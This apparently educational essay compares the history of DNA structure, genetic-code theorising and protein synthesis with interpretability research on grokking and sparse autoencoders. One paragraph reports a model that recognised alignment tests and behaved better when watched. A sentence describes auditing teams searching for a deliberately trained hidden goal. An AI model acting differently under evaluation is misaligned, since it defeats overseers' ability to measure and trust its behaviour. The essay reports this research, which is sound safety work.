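Bolinska (2018), in *Synthetic versus analytic approaches to protein and DNA structure determination*, explains why Pauling's order of work was more likely to succeed. Each fact eliminates some candidate structures, and a researcher should begin with facts that eliminate many candidates but are unlikely to eliminate the correct one. An X-ray photograph eliminated more candidates than a bond length did. But it recorded only the strength of the scattered waves, not their phases (where the crests fall), so several structures could produce the same picture, and pictures of large biological molecules were also blurry. A mistaken elimination undermines all the later reasoning, which then starts from the wrong set of candidates. Bolinska's estimates of how much each fact eliminated are rough, but the keratin case fits her account well.

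### Two models with three chains

Watson and Crick built their first model of DNA in late 1951, after Watson had heard Rosalind Franklin describe her X-ray work at King's College London. It had three twisted chains, with the sugar-phosphate backbones in the middle and the bases pointing outwards. Phosphate groups carry negative charges and repel each other, so Watson and Crick placed positive magnesium ions between them to hold the chains together. When Franklin saw the model, she objected that water molecules would surround the ions and keep them from binding the phosphates. Watson had also misremembered her figures for DNA's water content, which was about ten times what the model had room for. The phosphates had to be on the outside, where water could reach them. Crick later called the model "a fiasco" in a memoir excerpted in Critical Rationalism's *Francis Crick on the critical method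 in scientific research* (2012).

Pauling and Corey published a model in early 1953, again with three chains and the phosphates in the middle. They avoided the repulsion by giving each phosphate a hydrogen atom, which cancelled its charge, and they relied on hydrogen bonds between the phosphates to hold the chains together. But DNA is an acid, so in water its phosphates give up those hydrogens, which would leave the centre of the molecule full of negative charges with nothing to hold the chains together. Pauling and Corey had also packed the atoms in the centre too tightly, and they had relied on old photographs by William Astbury that, as Franklin had discovered, showed a mixture of two forms of DNA. Pauling was the world's leading structural chemist, and starting from chemistry was a good method that had already given him the alpha helix, but it failed here because he left out a piece of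 the chemistry.

### Fitting the bases together

Franklin had found that DNA takes a crystalline "A" form when fairly dry and a "B" form when wet. Her photographs of the B form showed the distinct X-shaped pattern that a helix produces. Spacings in the pattern showed that the bases lie 3.4 ångströms apart and that the helix makes a full turn every 34 ångströms, so each chain has ten bases per turn.

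The symmetry of the A form gave Crick another constraint, that the two chains run in opposite directions. Its crystals belonged to a class in which the molecule looks the same when turned upside down. A DNA chain has two different ends, so if both chains ran in the same direction, turning the molecule over would reverse them both and it would look different. If they run in opposite directions, each takes the other's place. Crick recognised the symmetry at once because he had studied haemoglobin crystals of the same class.

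The bases now had to fit inside a helix of constant width, although A and G are larger than T and C. Watson first tried pairing each base with its own kind, such as A with A. Jerry Donohue, a chemist who shared their office, told him that he was using the wrong forms of guanine and thymine. Some hydrogen atoms in these molecules can sit in either of two places, and their position determines which hydrogen bonds a base can form. The textbooks showed the wrong position. Watson cut the corrected shapes out of cardboard and found that A paired with T had the same overall shape as G paired with C. Other people had come close to this arrangement. *The discovery of hydrogen bonds in DNA* describes a two-chain model that Creeth proposed in 1948, which had neither a helix nor the correct pairs.

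Base pairing explained Chargaff's ratios, since every A has a T opposite it. It also resolved the objection that a regular molecule cannot carry information. The pairs are interchangeable in shape, so the backbone can be regular while the sequence varies freely. A single turn of the helix has ten pairs, which can form 4¹⁰ sequences, or just over a million.

### Franklin's share

Working under Franklin's guidance, her student Raymond Gosling took Photo 51, the photograph that made Watson confident about the helix (Attar 2023, *Publisher Correction*). According to *The DNA Story, Part III*, Gosling gave it to Franklin's colleague Maurice Wilkins in January 1953, and Wilkins showed it to Watson a few days later. In February Perutz gave Crick a report from the King's laboratory that contained the symmetry of the A form and Franklin's finding that the phosphates were on the outside. The report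 was arguably more useful than the photograph, because it helped determine the arrangement of the chains as well as their general shape.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it appalling that Watson and Crick used these data without Franklin's permission or even her knowledge. *What Rosalind Franklin truly contributed* (Cobb and Comfort, 2023) describes her as "an equal member of a quartet who solved the double helix". It credits her and Wilkins with posing the question, taking early steps towards the answer, supplying crucial data and verifying the result. It relies partly on a letter and an unpublished news article from 1953, which *What was Rosalind Franklin's true role* (Science News) reports as evidence that she knowingly collaborated. *The True Story Of Rosalind Franklin Is More Complicated Than You Think* (IFLScience) quotes the historian Howard Markel, who attributes her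 treatment to chauvinism and a long campaign to hide how much she had contributed. These historians disagree about what Franklin knew and how her colleagues treated her, but they agree that her data were essential.

In 1979 Crick blamed Franklin's difficulties largely on Franklin herself, whom he considered too determined to be scientifically sound and to avoid shortcuts. This is ungenerous, since her soundness about water saved him from his own shortcut in 1951. Whether she would have found the structure alone is uncertain. *The DNA Story* doubts it, because she was not building models, but according to Markel, Watson and Crick believed she would have found it within weeks.

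### Copying, and the problem of unwinding

If the two chains separate, each can serve as a template for a new partner, because an A on the old chain pairs only with a T on the new one. The result is two double helices with the same sequence as the original. Watson and Crick's first paper, in April 1953, mentioned this in a single sentence. Darden treats this inference as a case of forward chaining, which means reasoning from a known stage of a mechanism to the next. A second paper worked out the consequences, proposing that a mutation could occur when a base happened to be in its rarer chemical form during copying and so paired with the wrong partner. It also suggested that the sequence of bases was a code, an idea that soon attracted Gamow.

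The obvious objection was that the chains wind round each other and must separate to be copied. The *E. coli* chromosome has about 4.6 million base pairs and more than 400,000 turns, and the cell can copy it in about 40 minutes. Delbrück found this unwinding so implausible that in 1954 he proposed that the chains break and rejoin at every half-turn.

Watson and Crick set the difficulty aside. Sydney Brenner, a South African biologist who saw the model in its first weeks, later called this sort of assumption a "Don't Worry hypothesis". In *The first and second DNA structure papers*, a recollection recorded in 1994, he explains that one needs only a single plausible way round the problem, in this case an enzyme that separates the strands. His other example is protein folding. Critics had said that a cell would need extra genes to fold each protein chain, and the reply was that the chain would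 fold by itself. Both guesses were largely right. Cells have enzymes called helicases that separate the strands, and others called topoisomerases that cut and rejoin them to release the twist.

Some people still worried about how the strands could separate. Several groups later proposed that the strands lie side by side without winding round each other, and Crick, Wang and Bauer (1979) were still assembling evidence against such models 26 years after the discovery. Meanwhile the copying scheme had passed a test that did not depend on how the strands separated, because the scheme predicted where the old material would end up, whatever the enzyme turned out to be. This made it reasonable to postpone the problem.

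Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl carried out the test at Caltech. They grew *E. coli* for many generations on a heavy form of nitrogen, so that its DNA became slightly denser than usual, and then moved the bacteria to ordinary nitrogen. To separate heavy from light DNA, they invented a new method in which they dissolved the DNA in a solution of caesium chloride and spun it at 31,410 revolutions per minute for many hours (Meselson and Stahl, 1958). Spinning makes the solution denser towards the bottom of the tube, and DNA collects in a narrow band where the solution's density equals its own. Fully heavy and fully light DNA differ in density by less than 1 per cent (1.722 and 1.708 grams per cubic centimetre, according to Macmillan's biology textbook).

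| Copying scheme | After one round of copying | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Each new molecule has one old chain and one new | all at 1.715 | half at 1.715, half at 1.708 |
| The old molecule stays whole and the copy is all new | half at 1.722, half at 1.708 | a quarter at 1.722, the rest at 1.708 |
| Old and new pieces are mixed along every chain | all at 1.715 | all near 1.712 |

After one round of replication, Meselson and Stahl saw a single band halfway between heavy and light, which ruled out the second scheme. After two rounds, they saw equal bands of half-heavy and light DNA, which ruled out the third, Delbrück's. They used the cautious word "subunits" because the bands showed that each molecule had two lasting halves, but not that each half was a single chain.

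### When to ignore a fact

In the memoir that Critical Rationalism quotes, Crick concluded from the 5.1-ångström spot that researchers should not rely too heavily on any single piece of evidence, because it might be misleading. By his account, Watson, whom he called "a little more brash", took the stronger view that no good model ever accounts for all the facts, because some are bound to be misleading or wrong, and that anyone whose theory fits everything must have "carpentered" it.

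Watson's rule is partly right. If a field has twenty independent results and each has a 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all twenty are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. A theory that fits them all therefore probably fits at least one wrong result. But this doesn't show which result is wrong, and the rule becomes dangerous when people assume it is the one that disagrees with their model. Pauling had separate reasons to distrust the keratin spot, because his bond lengths came from many clear pictures of small molecules. He had no such reason to set aside the acidity of DNA in 1953, and Watson and Crick had none to disregard water in 1951, yet the rule would have justified keeping both failed models.

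The keratin spot was a good measurement that people had misread. Someone who sets a fact aside should therefore expect to explain it eventually, as Pauling and Crick did when they independently thought of the coiled helices. Setting facts aside is also much safer in a field where an experiment like Meselson and Stahl's is likely to follow within a few years.

### Addition on a circle

Interpretability researchers have also found a structure that suggested its function. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add whole numbers modulo 113, so the count returns to 0 after 112. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised these, but it answered the remaining pairs correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed success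 grokking.

Tom Lieberum, one of the team, noticed that values inside the network rose and fell in regular waves as the input number increased. The researchers then took the lists of numbers the network uses to represent its inputs and applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were more than negligible, and the later parts of the network used only five. An X-ray photograph also records Fourier components, but it lacks their phases. Crystallographers had to guess these, while Nanda and colleagues had the complete values.

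A cosine wave and a sine wave of the same frequency are the two coordinates of a point moving round a circle. If the network placed numbers on circles, it could add them by adding angles, for which there are standard identities:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

An ordinary clock, the example in Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, shows how this works. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1. Each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300°, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.866, and 3 is at 90°, with cosine 0 and sine 1. The identities give

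cosine of the sum = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866

sine of the sum = −0.866 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

which is the point at 30°, or 1 o'clock. To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate c a score equal to the cosine of the angle between c and this point. Candidate 1 scores 1, candidate 2 scores 0.866 and candidate 7, on the opposite side, scores −1.

With all 113 numbers on one circle, the nearest wrong answer would score 0.998, too close to the right answer's 1. The network therefore uses five circles and adds their scores. Increasing a number by one moves its point 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 places round, depending on the circle. If the circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

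To test this account, Nanda and colleagues replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in the middle layer with the formulas it implied, and the network's loss, a measure of its error, rose by only 3 per cent. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the loss much higher, while removing all the others reduced the loss by 70 per cent. They also used the account to look at training, and found that the circular mechanism had formed well before the network's answers on new pairs suddenly improved, which nobody could have seen from the answers alone.

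### Clocks and pizzas

These tests were stronger evidence about which frequencies the network used than about how it combined them. Zhong and colleagues, working modulo 59, trained a similar network with fixed attention, so that it could not easily multiply one input by another as the clock method requires. They concluded that it used a different method, which they named the Pizza. The network averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle. For 10 and 3 the average is (0.25, 0.067), which lies at 15°, half the angle of the answer. For 12 and 1, which have the same sum, the average is also at 15° but much further from the centre. For 7 and 6, which also have that sum, it is on the same line but on the opposite side of the centre. Each answer therefore has its own pair of opposite slices of the circle.

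A weakness in the Pizza method made it detectable. Two numbers on opposite sides of the circle average to the centre, where all the slices meet, so a network using this method should favour its answer less strongly when the inputs are far apart on the circle. Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in the fixed-attention network but not in the ordinary one. When they restricted the fixed-attention network to one circle, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in its outputs, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock formula.

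This was hard to reconcile with the claim in *Zoom In* that similar circuits form in different networks. Separately trained networks, unlike organisms, have no common ancestor that would explain such similarities. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argued in response that both methods are versions of one strategy. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of neighbours on its own circle, and only the right answer belongs to every set. The strategy resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, the only whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10.

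In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and looked at whole groups of neurons together. Both networks had the filled disc of the Pizza, including the one that was supposed to be a Clock, as did hundreds of newly trained networks. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) had already shown how ordinary neurons could compute the cosine of the sum from such averages, with many neurons at different phases together approximating an integral.

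If this is right, Nanda and colleagues identified the circles, the frequencies and the final scores correctly but were wrong about an intermediate step. The measures that separate Clocks from Pizzas also need careful interpretation. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), every network scored between 0.976 and 0.990 on Zhong and colleagues' main measure, well into the Clock range. But these networks receive the two numbers through separate weights, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues had found that such networks keep the two circles apart, which would produce a high score even without a Clock.

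Multiplication modulo a prime at first looked much messier, because networks seemed to use every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the choice of coordinates. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Relabelling each number by its exponent turned multiplication into addition and left only a few frequencies. Astbury's photographs of DNA had been confusing for a similar reason until Franklin separated the molecule's two forms.

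Some of this also holds in models not built for arithmetic. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) found that three large language models represent numbers on helices, which combine several circles with a straight line for size. The models form a helix for a + b before they answer. The paper also concludes that they use the Clock method, but this is less certain because the Pizza method also ends with a point on the circle at the angle of the sum.

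## The coding problem: eight years of theory without the code

Watson and Crick had suggested that the sequence of bases in DNA is a code, but not how the code worked. Gamow, better known for his work on the Big Bang, read about the double helix in June 1953 and had sent a proposed answer to *Nature* by October. He had little data. Nobody could yet read the sequence of bases in any nucleic acid. Frederick Sanger had worked out the order of the amino acids in insulin, but for other proteins chemists had only pieces of the sequence, some just two or three amino acids long.

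Crick and others later used the name "coding problem" for the question of how a sequence of four kinds of base can determine a sequence of twenty kinds of amino acid. One base can specify only four amino acids, and a pair only 4 × 4 = 16. Three bases give 64 combinations, which is enough but seemed far too many. Much of the theoretical work of the next eight years went into explaining why 64 triplets should yield exactly 20 amino acids.

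### Gamow's diamonds

Gamow supposed that amino acids line up directly on the double helix. In his model, which Roth describes in *Deciphering the Genetic Code*, the helix has diamond-shaped holes with a base at each of the four corners, and each kind of amino acid fits one kind of hole. The left and right corners are a base pair, so either one determines the other. That leaves three free choices among four bases, or 64 possible diamonds.

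Gamow then assumed that a diamond would hold the same amino acid if its left and right corners, or its top and bottom corners, swapped places. Since order no longer matters, the left and right corners can form only two distinct pairs, A–T or G–C. The top and bottom corners can form ten, four with matching bases and six with different bases. That gives 2 × 10 = 20 kinds of diamond.

This was a striking result, but Gamow had little reason to expect 20. Chemists knew of other naturally occurring amino acids, and according to Roth, Gamow had simply kept the first 20 from a list of the 25 most common. *The Roots of Bioinformatics* notes that his selection included some rare ones and left out some that belonged there. Watson and Crick drew up the correct list, which also had 20 entries. They had to assemble it from scattered and confused publications, according to the National Library of Medicine's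 *Defining the Genetic Coding Problem, 1954-1957*. In his Nobel lecture of December 1962, reprinted in Science in the Classroom's *Can Crick crack the code?*, Crick said they made the list in the summer of 1953 in response to a letter from Gamow.

In 1954 Gamow and Watson founded the RNA Tie Club, whose twenty members each stood for an amino acid. Futility Closet's *RNA Tie Club* (2017) lists Chargaff as lysine and the physicists Richard Feynman and Edward Teller as glycine and leucine. Every member received a tie with a green and yellow helix. The club never met officially, but its members sent each other informal notes in which they could try out ideas too speculative to publish.

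### Ruling out overlapping codes

Gamow's diamonds overlap. The same base is the bottom corner of one diamond, a side corner of the next and the top corner of the one after that, so each amino acid shares two of its three bases with its neighbour. The overlap avoids the question of where one triplet stops and the next begins, but it restricts which amino acids can sit next to each other.

Crick used the restriction against Gamow in a note to the club in early 1955. By Roth's account, he found that the diamond code allows only one kind of amino acid to appear on both sides of a given amino acid, but known proteins contained both serine–tyrosine–serine and leucine–tyrosine–leucine. Crick also objected more generally that changing one base in an overlapping code should normally alter two or three amino acids in a row. The insulins of two mammals differed at only one position, with glycine in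 one and serine in the other.

The neighbour argument refuted only Gamow's own assignment of triplets to amino acids, and a huge number of others were possible. In a 1994 interview for Web of Stories, Brenner recalled a computer specialist's estimate that eliminating them all one by one would have required starting in the last days of Rome, with a computer a million times more powerful than the one available.

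Brenner saw that he could reject the whole family of overlapping codes by counting. If each triplet starts one base after the last, two neighbouring amino acids together depend on only four bases. Four bases have 4⁴ = 256 possible sequences, while twenty amino acids can form 20 × 20 = 400 ordered pairs. Any such code would therefore rule out at least 144 pairs, whichever amino acid each triplet encoded.

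Brenner had too few sequences to show directly that more than 256 pairs occur, so he first treated the known pairs as a random sample. Such a sample could reveal only a small difference. For example, 200 pairs would include on average about 157 different ones if all 400 were allowed and equally common, and about 139 if only 256 were. Brenner could therefore conclude only that overlapping codes were unlikely, not that they were impossible.

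Brenner's 1957 proof did not depend on statistics. In an overlapping code, the triplet CAG can be followed only by AGA, AGC, AGG or AGT, because its last two bases are also the first two of the next triplet. Every triplet likewise has at most four possible predecessors. An amino acid found with 13 different neighbours on one side must therefore have at least four triplets, since three would allow only 12. Brenner worked out this minimum for each amino acid from the known sequences. Project Biodiversify's *Dr. Sydney Brenner* (2020) explains that these minimums added up to more than the 64 available triplets.

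This argument did not rule out a code whose neighbouring triplets shared only one base, because two neighbouring amino acids would then depend on five bases, which have 1,024 possible sequences. But the objection about single changes still applied, and by 1962 Crick could support it with mutations in human haemoglobin and in a plant virus, which typically altered only one amino acid.

### A code without commas

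If triplets do not overlap, the cell has to group the bases correctly. The sequence ACAGTC could be ACA and GTC, but starting one base late would give CAG, and starting two bases late would give AGT. Nothing in the molecule's regular backbone marks the right place to start.

In *Comma-less Codes*, a note for the Tie Club, Crick, Griffith and Orgel (1956) considered two ways the bases could be read in the right triplets. Amino acids might fill the template strictly in order from one end, so that the first triplet fixed all the rest. Or the code might be built so that wrong groupings never stood for an amino acid. They had no evidence for or against the first idea, which later proved correct, and they chose to develop the second.

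They supposed that some triplets make sense, meaning that they specify an amino acid, and that the others are nonsense. Wherever two sensible triplets stand side by side, the triplets that straddle the join must be nonsense. The greatest possible number of sensible triplets then follows in two steps:

1. AAA must be nonsense. If it specified an amino acid, two of that amino acid in a row would give AAAAAA, which could be read from several starting points. The same goes for CCC, GGG and TTT, which leaves 60 triplets.
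2. The 60 fall into groups of three that are rotations of one another, such as ACG, CGA and GAC. If ACG makes sense, so must ACGACG, which contains both CGA and GAC across the join. Only one triplet in each group can therefore make sense, which leaves at most 60 ÷ 3 = 20.

Crick and colleagues also showed that a code can reach this limit. With the bases in alphabetical order, a triplet qualifies if its middle base comes later than its first and no earlier than its last. ACA and GTC both qualify. CAG fails because its middle base comes before its first, and AGT fails because its last base comes after its middle one. Exactly 20 triplets satisfy the rule. Triplets read one base late always fail the first condition, and those read two bases late always fail the second.

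The scheme solved the problem of grouping and seemed to explain why life uses only twenty amino acids. According to Edge's *Beautiful, Elegant, And … Absolutely Wrong*, the reasoning was that a larger set would have been mathematically impossible. Roth reports that the scheme dominated thinking about the code for several years. Crick and colleagues were more cautious than their readers. They opened the note with Francis Bacon's warning that "the subtlety of nature is greater many times than the subtlety of argument" and ended it by saying that the idea might conceivably matter to biology but "in any case it makes a nice problem".

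### How much the number 20 proved

Brenner told Goldstein (*On Francis Crick, the genetic code, and a clever kid*, 2018) that 20 became "the magic number" and that people assumed any scheme that produced it must be at least partly right. This reasoning is often sound. A theory that yields a known number without adjustment deserves some credit, as long as few wrong theories would also yield it.

Many wrong theories of the code produced the number 20. In *Genetic Coding*, the mathematician Golomb (1962) called it a persistent curse of the subject that almost any arbitrary extra constraint would turn 64 triplets into 20 classes. By 1955 Gamow himself had found a second way to get 20, working with the biochemist Martynas Yčas. In their combination code, the triplets do not overlap and the order of the bases within a triplet doesn't matter, so AAC, ACA and CAA all specify the same amino acid.

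| Scheme | How it gets to 20 | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond code | 2 kinds of base pair × 10 combinations of end bases | forbids known neighbours |
| Combination code | 4 triplets of one base + 12 with two alike + 4 with all different | fits the 1961–62 experiments only by special pleading |
| Comma-free code | (64 − 4) ÷ 3 | UUU specifies an amino acid |

These three schemes contradict one another, so at least two of them had to give 20 by coincidence, and in fact all three did. The theorists also knew in advance that they needed to get 20. Someone who tries one constraint after another and writes up only those that give 20 will produce a series of matching papers, whether or not any of them is right. The match could have been stronger evidence if a scheme had predicted the number of amino acids before it was known.

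Crick seems to have understood this. Five years into the work, he wrote that the comma-free code "may be complete nonsense, or it may be the heart of the matter". Goldstein points out that Crick had considered redundant codes, in which several triplets specify one amino acid, as early as 1955, yet remained attached to schemes with exactly 20 meaningful triplets. In 1950 he had sent his ten-year-old son Michael a book on ciphers, and Michael devised a redundant cipher that used several symbols for each common letter. Crick and a mathematician friend gave up on it after two days, and Michael never told them how it worked.

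The comma-free code at least had testable consequences. Golomb and Lloyd Welch proved in 1957 that no message written in such a code can repeat a base more than three times in a row. Runs of five are easy to rule out, because any five consecutive bases contain a complete triplet in the correct grouping, and a triplet of identical bases is nonsense. Chemists later found runs of four and five in DNA. Then in 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei found by experiment that UUU specifies phenylalanine, which no comma-free code permits. A weaker form of the idea has survived. *A role for circular code properties in translation* describes "circular" codes, found in the 1990s, which also reveal the correct grouping, though less immediately.

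By the end of 1962, Crick thought the assignment of triplets to amino acids might be the result of a series of historical accidents. If so, he said, guessing codons made little sense, and each would have to be proved separately. Theorists could not have deduced the code from the numbers of triplets (64) and amino acids (20), because its details did not follow from any numerical principle.

### What the theorists contributed

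The theorists' eight years of work were still useful. In the same 1955 note that refuted the diamond code, Crick wrote that without Gamow "the whole [code] problem would have been neglected" (quoted in Fry, 2022, *Crick's Adaptor Hypothesis and the Discovery of Transfer RNA*). Golomb agreed that Gamow's main contribution was recognising and stating the problem. The standard list of amino acids came directly out of the correspondence with Gamow, and Crick's criticism of Gamow's template led to the correct hypothesis that small adaptor molecules carry the amino acids.

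The wrong codes also made clear what a right one would have to specify. In *'Genetic Coding' Reconsidered*, Stegmann (2015) found well over a dozen published and unpublished proposals from 1953 to 1958. They differed over how many bases make up a unit, whether units overlap, whether several units can specify one amino acid, whether reading has a direction, and whether amino acids touch the template directly. He calls the codes mechanism sketches that offered "how-possibly" explanations, meaning they described how a sequence of bases might order amino acids without evidence that it works that way. Crick's 1962 summary of the code's known properties largely answered the questions on which these proposals had differed.

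The theoretical results that lasted were mostly negative. Brenner's proof used a few lines of reasoning and real sequences to rule out an entire family of codes, and nobody had to revisit it. The positive proposals needed much more information than anyone had. Fry argues that theories about complicated molecular systems usually fail in this way, because they leave out parts that nobody has discovered yet. But theory took few resources, and biochemists lost very little by ignoring it. Crick and Brenner had more at stake, having worked on the problem from 1953 until 1961, when, as Nautilus' *The Thrill of Defeat* recounts, others beat them to it.

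### Superposition and the search for features

In the early 2020s, interpretability researchers also had a plausible hypothesis about how neural networks store information but no direct way to read it. The hypothesis, called superposition, was that networks represent more features than they have neurons, using directions that overlap slightly.

How well this works depends on the number of neurons and on how many features are active at once. In a layer with n neurons, two directions chosen at random typically overlap by about 1/√n. This overlap is large for two neurons, but for 512 it is about 0.044, so a feature present at strength 5 changes the measurement of an unrelated feature by only about 0.2. If twenty such features are active, their contributions partly cancel and total about 1. If 400 are active, the total is more than 4, nearly as much as for a feature that is actually present.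 A network can therefore use superposition only if most features are absent most of the time, as is likely for features like "Hebrew text" or "a bridge".

Sparse autoencoders use this fact to work backwards from the activations to the features. The first part of the autoencoder, the encoder, converts a layer's activations into a long list of strengths, one for each candidate feature, and sets the weak ones to zero. The second part, the decoder, multiplies each candidate's direction by its strength and adds the results together to rebuild the activations. In the standard version, training adjusts both parts to minimise

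(reconstruction error)² + λ × (sum of the strengths)

where λ is a number that the researcher chooses. The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards using few features.

If a layer's two neurons have activations (4, 3), an autoencoder could describe them as 4 of the first neuron plus 3 of the second. If it has a "car" feature with the direction (0.8, 0.6), it could also describe them as 5 of car. Both descriptions are exact, but the strengths sum to 7 in the first and 5 in the second, so training favours the car feature. Over millions of examples, training produces directions that describe common patterns with a small total strength. Researchers name the features only afterwards, by looking at the inputs that activate each one most strongly.

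The two terms also trade off against each other. With λ = 0.1, the total is lowest when the strength of car is 4.95 instead of 5, because the small error adds less to the total than the reduced penalty removes. With λ = 1, the best strength is 4.5. A sparse autoencoder of this type therefore always reconstructs the activations with a slight error, and the researcher decides how much accuracy to give up for a shorter description.

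*Towards Monosemanticity*, published by Anthropic researchers in October 2023, used a sparse autoencoder to decompose a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features. Many of these features responded to one recognisable thing, such as DNA sequences, legal language or Hebrew text, whereas the neurons had responded to mixtures. This looked like a solution to the field's main obstacle, because most other work in interpretability would become far easier if any activation could be rewritten as a list of understandable features. Many groups started to build their own sparse autoencoders.

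### Better scores and harder tasks

Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. The team and others tried new designs and compared them mainly on two measures: how many features were active at once, and how much accuracy was lost, either in rebuilding the activations or in the model's predictions when the rebuilt activations replaced the originals. They improved these scores and showed that the method still worked on the largest models.

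The team later judged that it had made significant tactical errors. In the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, it had learned little about whether sparse autoencoders gave an interpretable account of any activation. A perfect reconstruction would have been impressive, but nobody expected one. It was unclear how to interpret an error that was smaller but still substantial. The features might be nearly right, or the autoencoder might have found a more efficient set of wrong ones.

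The researchers learned much more when they gave sparse autoencoders a job that other methods could also do. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built from a few understandable features would work better on unfamiliar kinds of data than an ordinary probe, but it mostly did not. Sparse autoencoders did similarly poorly at unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model.

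In 2025, Anthropic's existing alignment tests found misaligned behaviour in 0 per cent of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction for "this is an evaluation" from the model's activations, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8 per cent. This was a practical success for interpretability, but it came from ordinary steering. Sparse autoencoders did no better at the task, although researchers had developed them partly in the hope of finding cleaner directions for this purpose.

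As a result, the DeepMind team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, and some researchers elsewhere went back to individual neurons. However, in each task where sparse autoencoders lost, the researchers already knew what they were looking for, and could collect examples of it and train a probe or compute a steering direction. Sparse autoencoders have an advantage when nobody knows what to look for, because they produce a list of candidates without being given examples.

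Several results suggest that sparse autoencoders are useful for discovery. Researchers using them found that language models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, which may help explain why the models sometimes invent answers. They also found signs that models plan ahead. In a blind exercise, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to have a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, and sparse autoencoders were among the tools that helped them. The DeepMind team accepts that the method is powerful for this sort of discovery, but argued that the field had invested more in it than its usefulness justified, and that reconstruction scores would never have revealed the overinvestment.

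In both episodes researchers relied on a number that wrong answers could also produce. A coding scheme could yield the number 20 without being the genetic code, and a sparse autoencoder can score well without finding the features a network uses, because training optimizes only the score. But the autoencoders were more closely tied to evidence than the proposed codes were. Researchers trained them on real activations, looked at what each feature responded to, and changed the features to see how the model's behavior changed. Some of the features were useful even though the larger hope for the method was in doubt, whereas the comma-free code had no such partial success.

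Interpretability researchers could also check their work more easily than the Tie Club could. In 1954 nobody could give a cell a chosen RNA sequence and see which protein it made, so the Tie Club could judge its codes by little except amino acid sequences and its own sense of elegance. By early 2024, interpretability researchers could train a simple probe on the same data as a sparse autoencoder and compare the two in an afternoon.

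## Transfer RNA: found at the bench and predicted on paper

While members of the RNA Tie Club were exchanging notes about codes, Paul Zamecnik, a doctor at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, was trying to get protein synthesis to work outside a cell. He had started in 1945 by asking whether cancer cells make protein differently from normal cells, a question unrelated to codes, and he tried to separate the process into its parts without a firm idea of how it worked.

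The usual theory was that the enzymes that cut proteins could also run in reverse and join amino acids. Each of these enzymes cuts only between particular amino acids, so several working together might build a particular sequence. Henry Borsook at Caltech had evidence that joining amino acids takes energy, which the theory did not account for, but the theory survived into the early 1950s. According to Fry, Zamecnik still accepted it in 1950. In *An Historical Account of Protein Synthesis, with Current Overtones* (1969), Zamecnik recalled that he and Ivan Frantz ended their 1950 summary of the field with Robert Frost's couplet about people who dance in a ring and suppose while the secret sits in the middle.

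### Protein from broken cells

After the war, nuclear reactors began to supply laboratories with radioactive carbon. Robert Loftfield, a chemist who joined Zamecnik in 1948, had worked out how to build it into two amino acids, alanine and glycine, which let the group detect newly made protein. They gave liver tissue a radioactive amino acid, used acid to make the proteins clump together, washed away the free amino acids, and measured the remaining radioactivity. Rheinberger explains in *A Brief History of Protein Biosynthesis and Ribosome Research* that the group used rat liver, though bacteria would have been simpler, because cancer programmes paid for much of this work.

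At first Zamecnik's group used thin slices of liver, in which most cells were still whole. A neighbouring laboratory had just found that dinitrophenol interferes with how cells make ATP, the molecule that supplies energy for most of a cell's chemistry. When the group added dinitrophenol to the slices, the proteins stopped taking up radioactivity. Protein synthesis therefore seemed to need ATP.

Nobody could remove a single component from a slice, so researchers next broke the cells open. In 1951 Philip Siekevitz ground up rat liver and spun it in a centrifuge, where the heavier parts of the cell sink first. This separated the liver into fractions of nuclei, mitochondria (which make most of a cell's ATP), microsomes (much smaller particles rich in RNA) and leftover liquid. No fraction took up amino acids by itself, but the recombined fractions did. By 1953 the group had a gentler way of grinding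 and a much faster centrifuge, and needed only the microsomes and the clear liquid above them, plus ATP and a means of renewing it. They now had a cell-free system, an extract of broken cells that still carries out a process of the living cell.

Finding radioactive protein in an extract did not prove that the extract had made any protein. A radioactive amino acid can stick to an existing protein or attach to it through an unrelated reaction, and this explained some early reports of protein synthesis in extracts. Rheinberger calls this problem one of the biggest concerns of everyone in the field between 1950 and 1955. Zamecnik's group spent three years showing that their radioactive amino acids had formed peptide bonds, the strong links in a protein chain.

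Several checks suggested that the amino acids were being built into protein and not just sticking to it. Sticking needs no ATP. Each fraction also contained plenty of protein for an amino acid to stick to, yet neither fraction worked alone. Some other reaction might also have needed ATP and both fractions, but in 1954 Zamecnik and Elizabeth Keller confirmed that they were measuring protein synthesis. Nirenberg and Matthaei, who used a bacterial extract to identify the first codon, later added more checks. In *The Dependence of Cell-Free Protein Synthesis in E. coli* (1961), they showed that antibiotics and an RNA-destroying enzyme stopped the reaction.

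### An RNA that nobody was looking for

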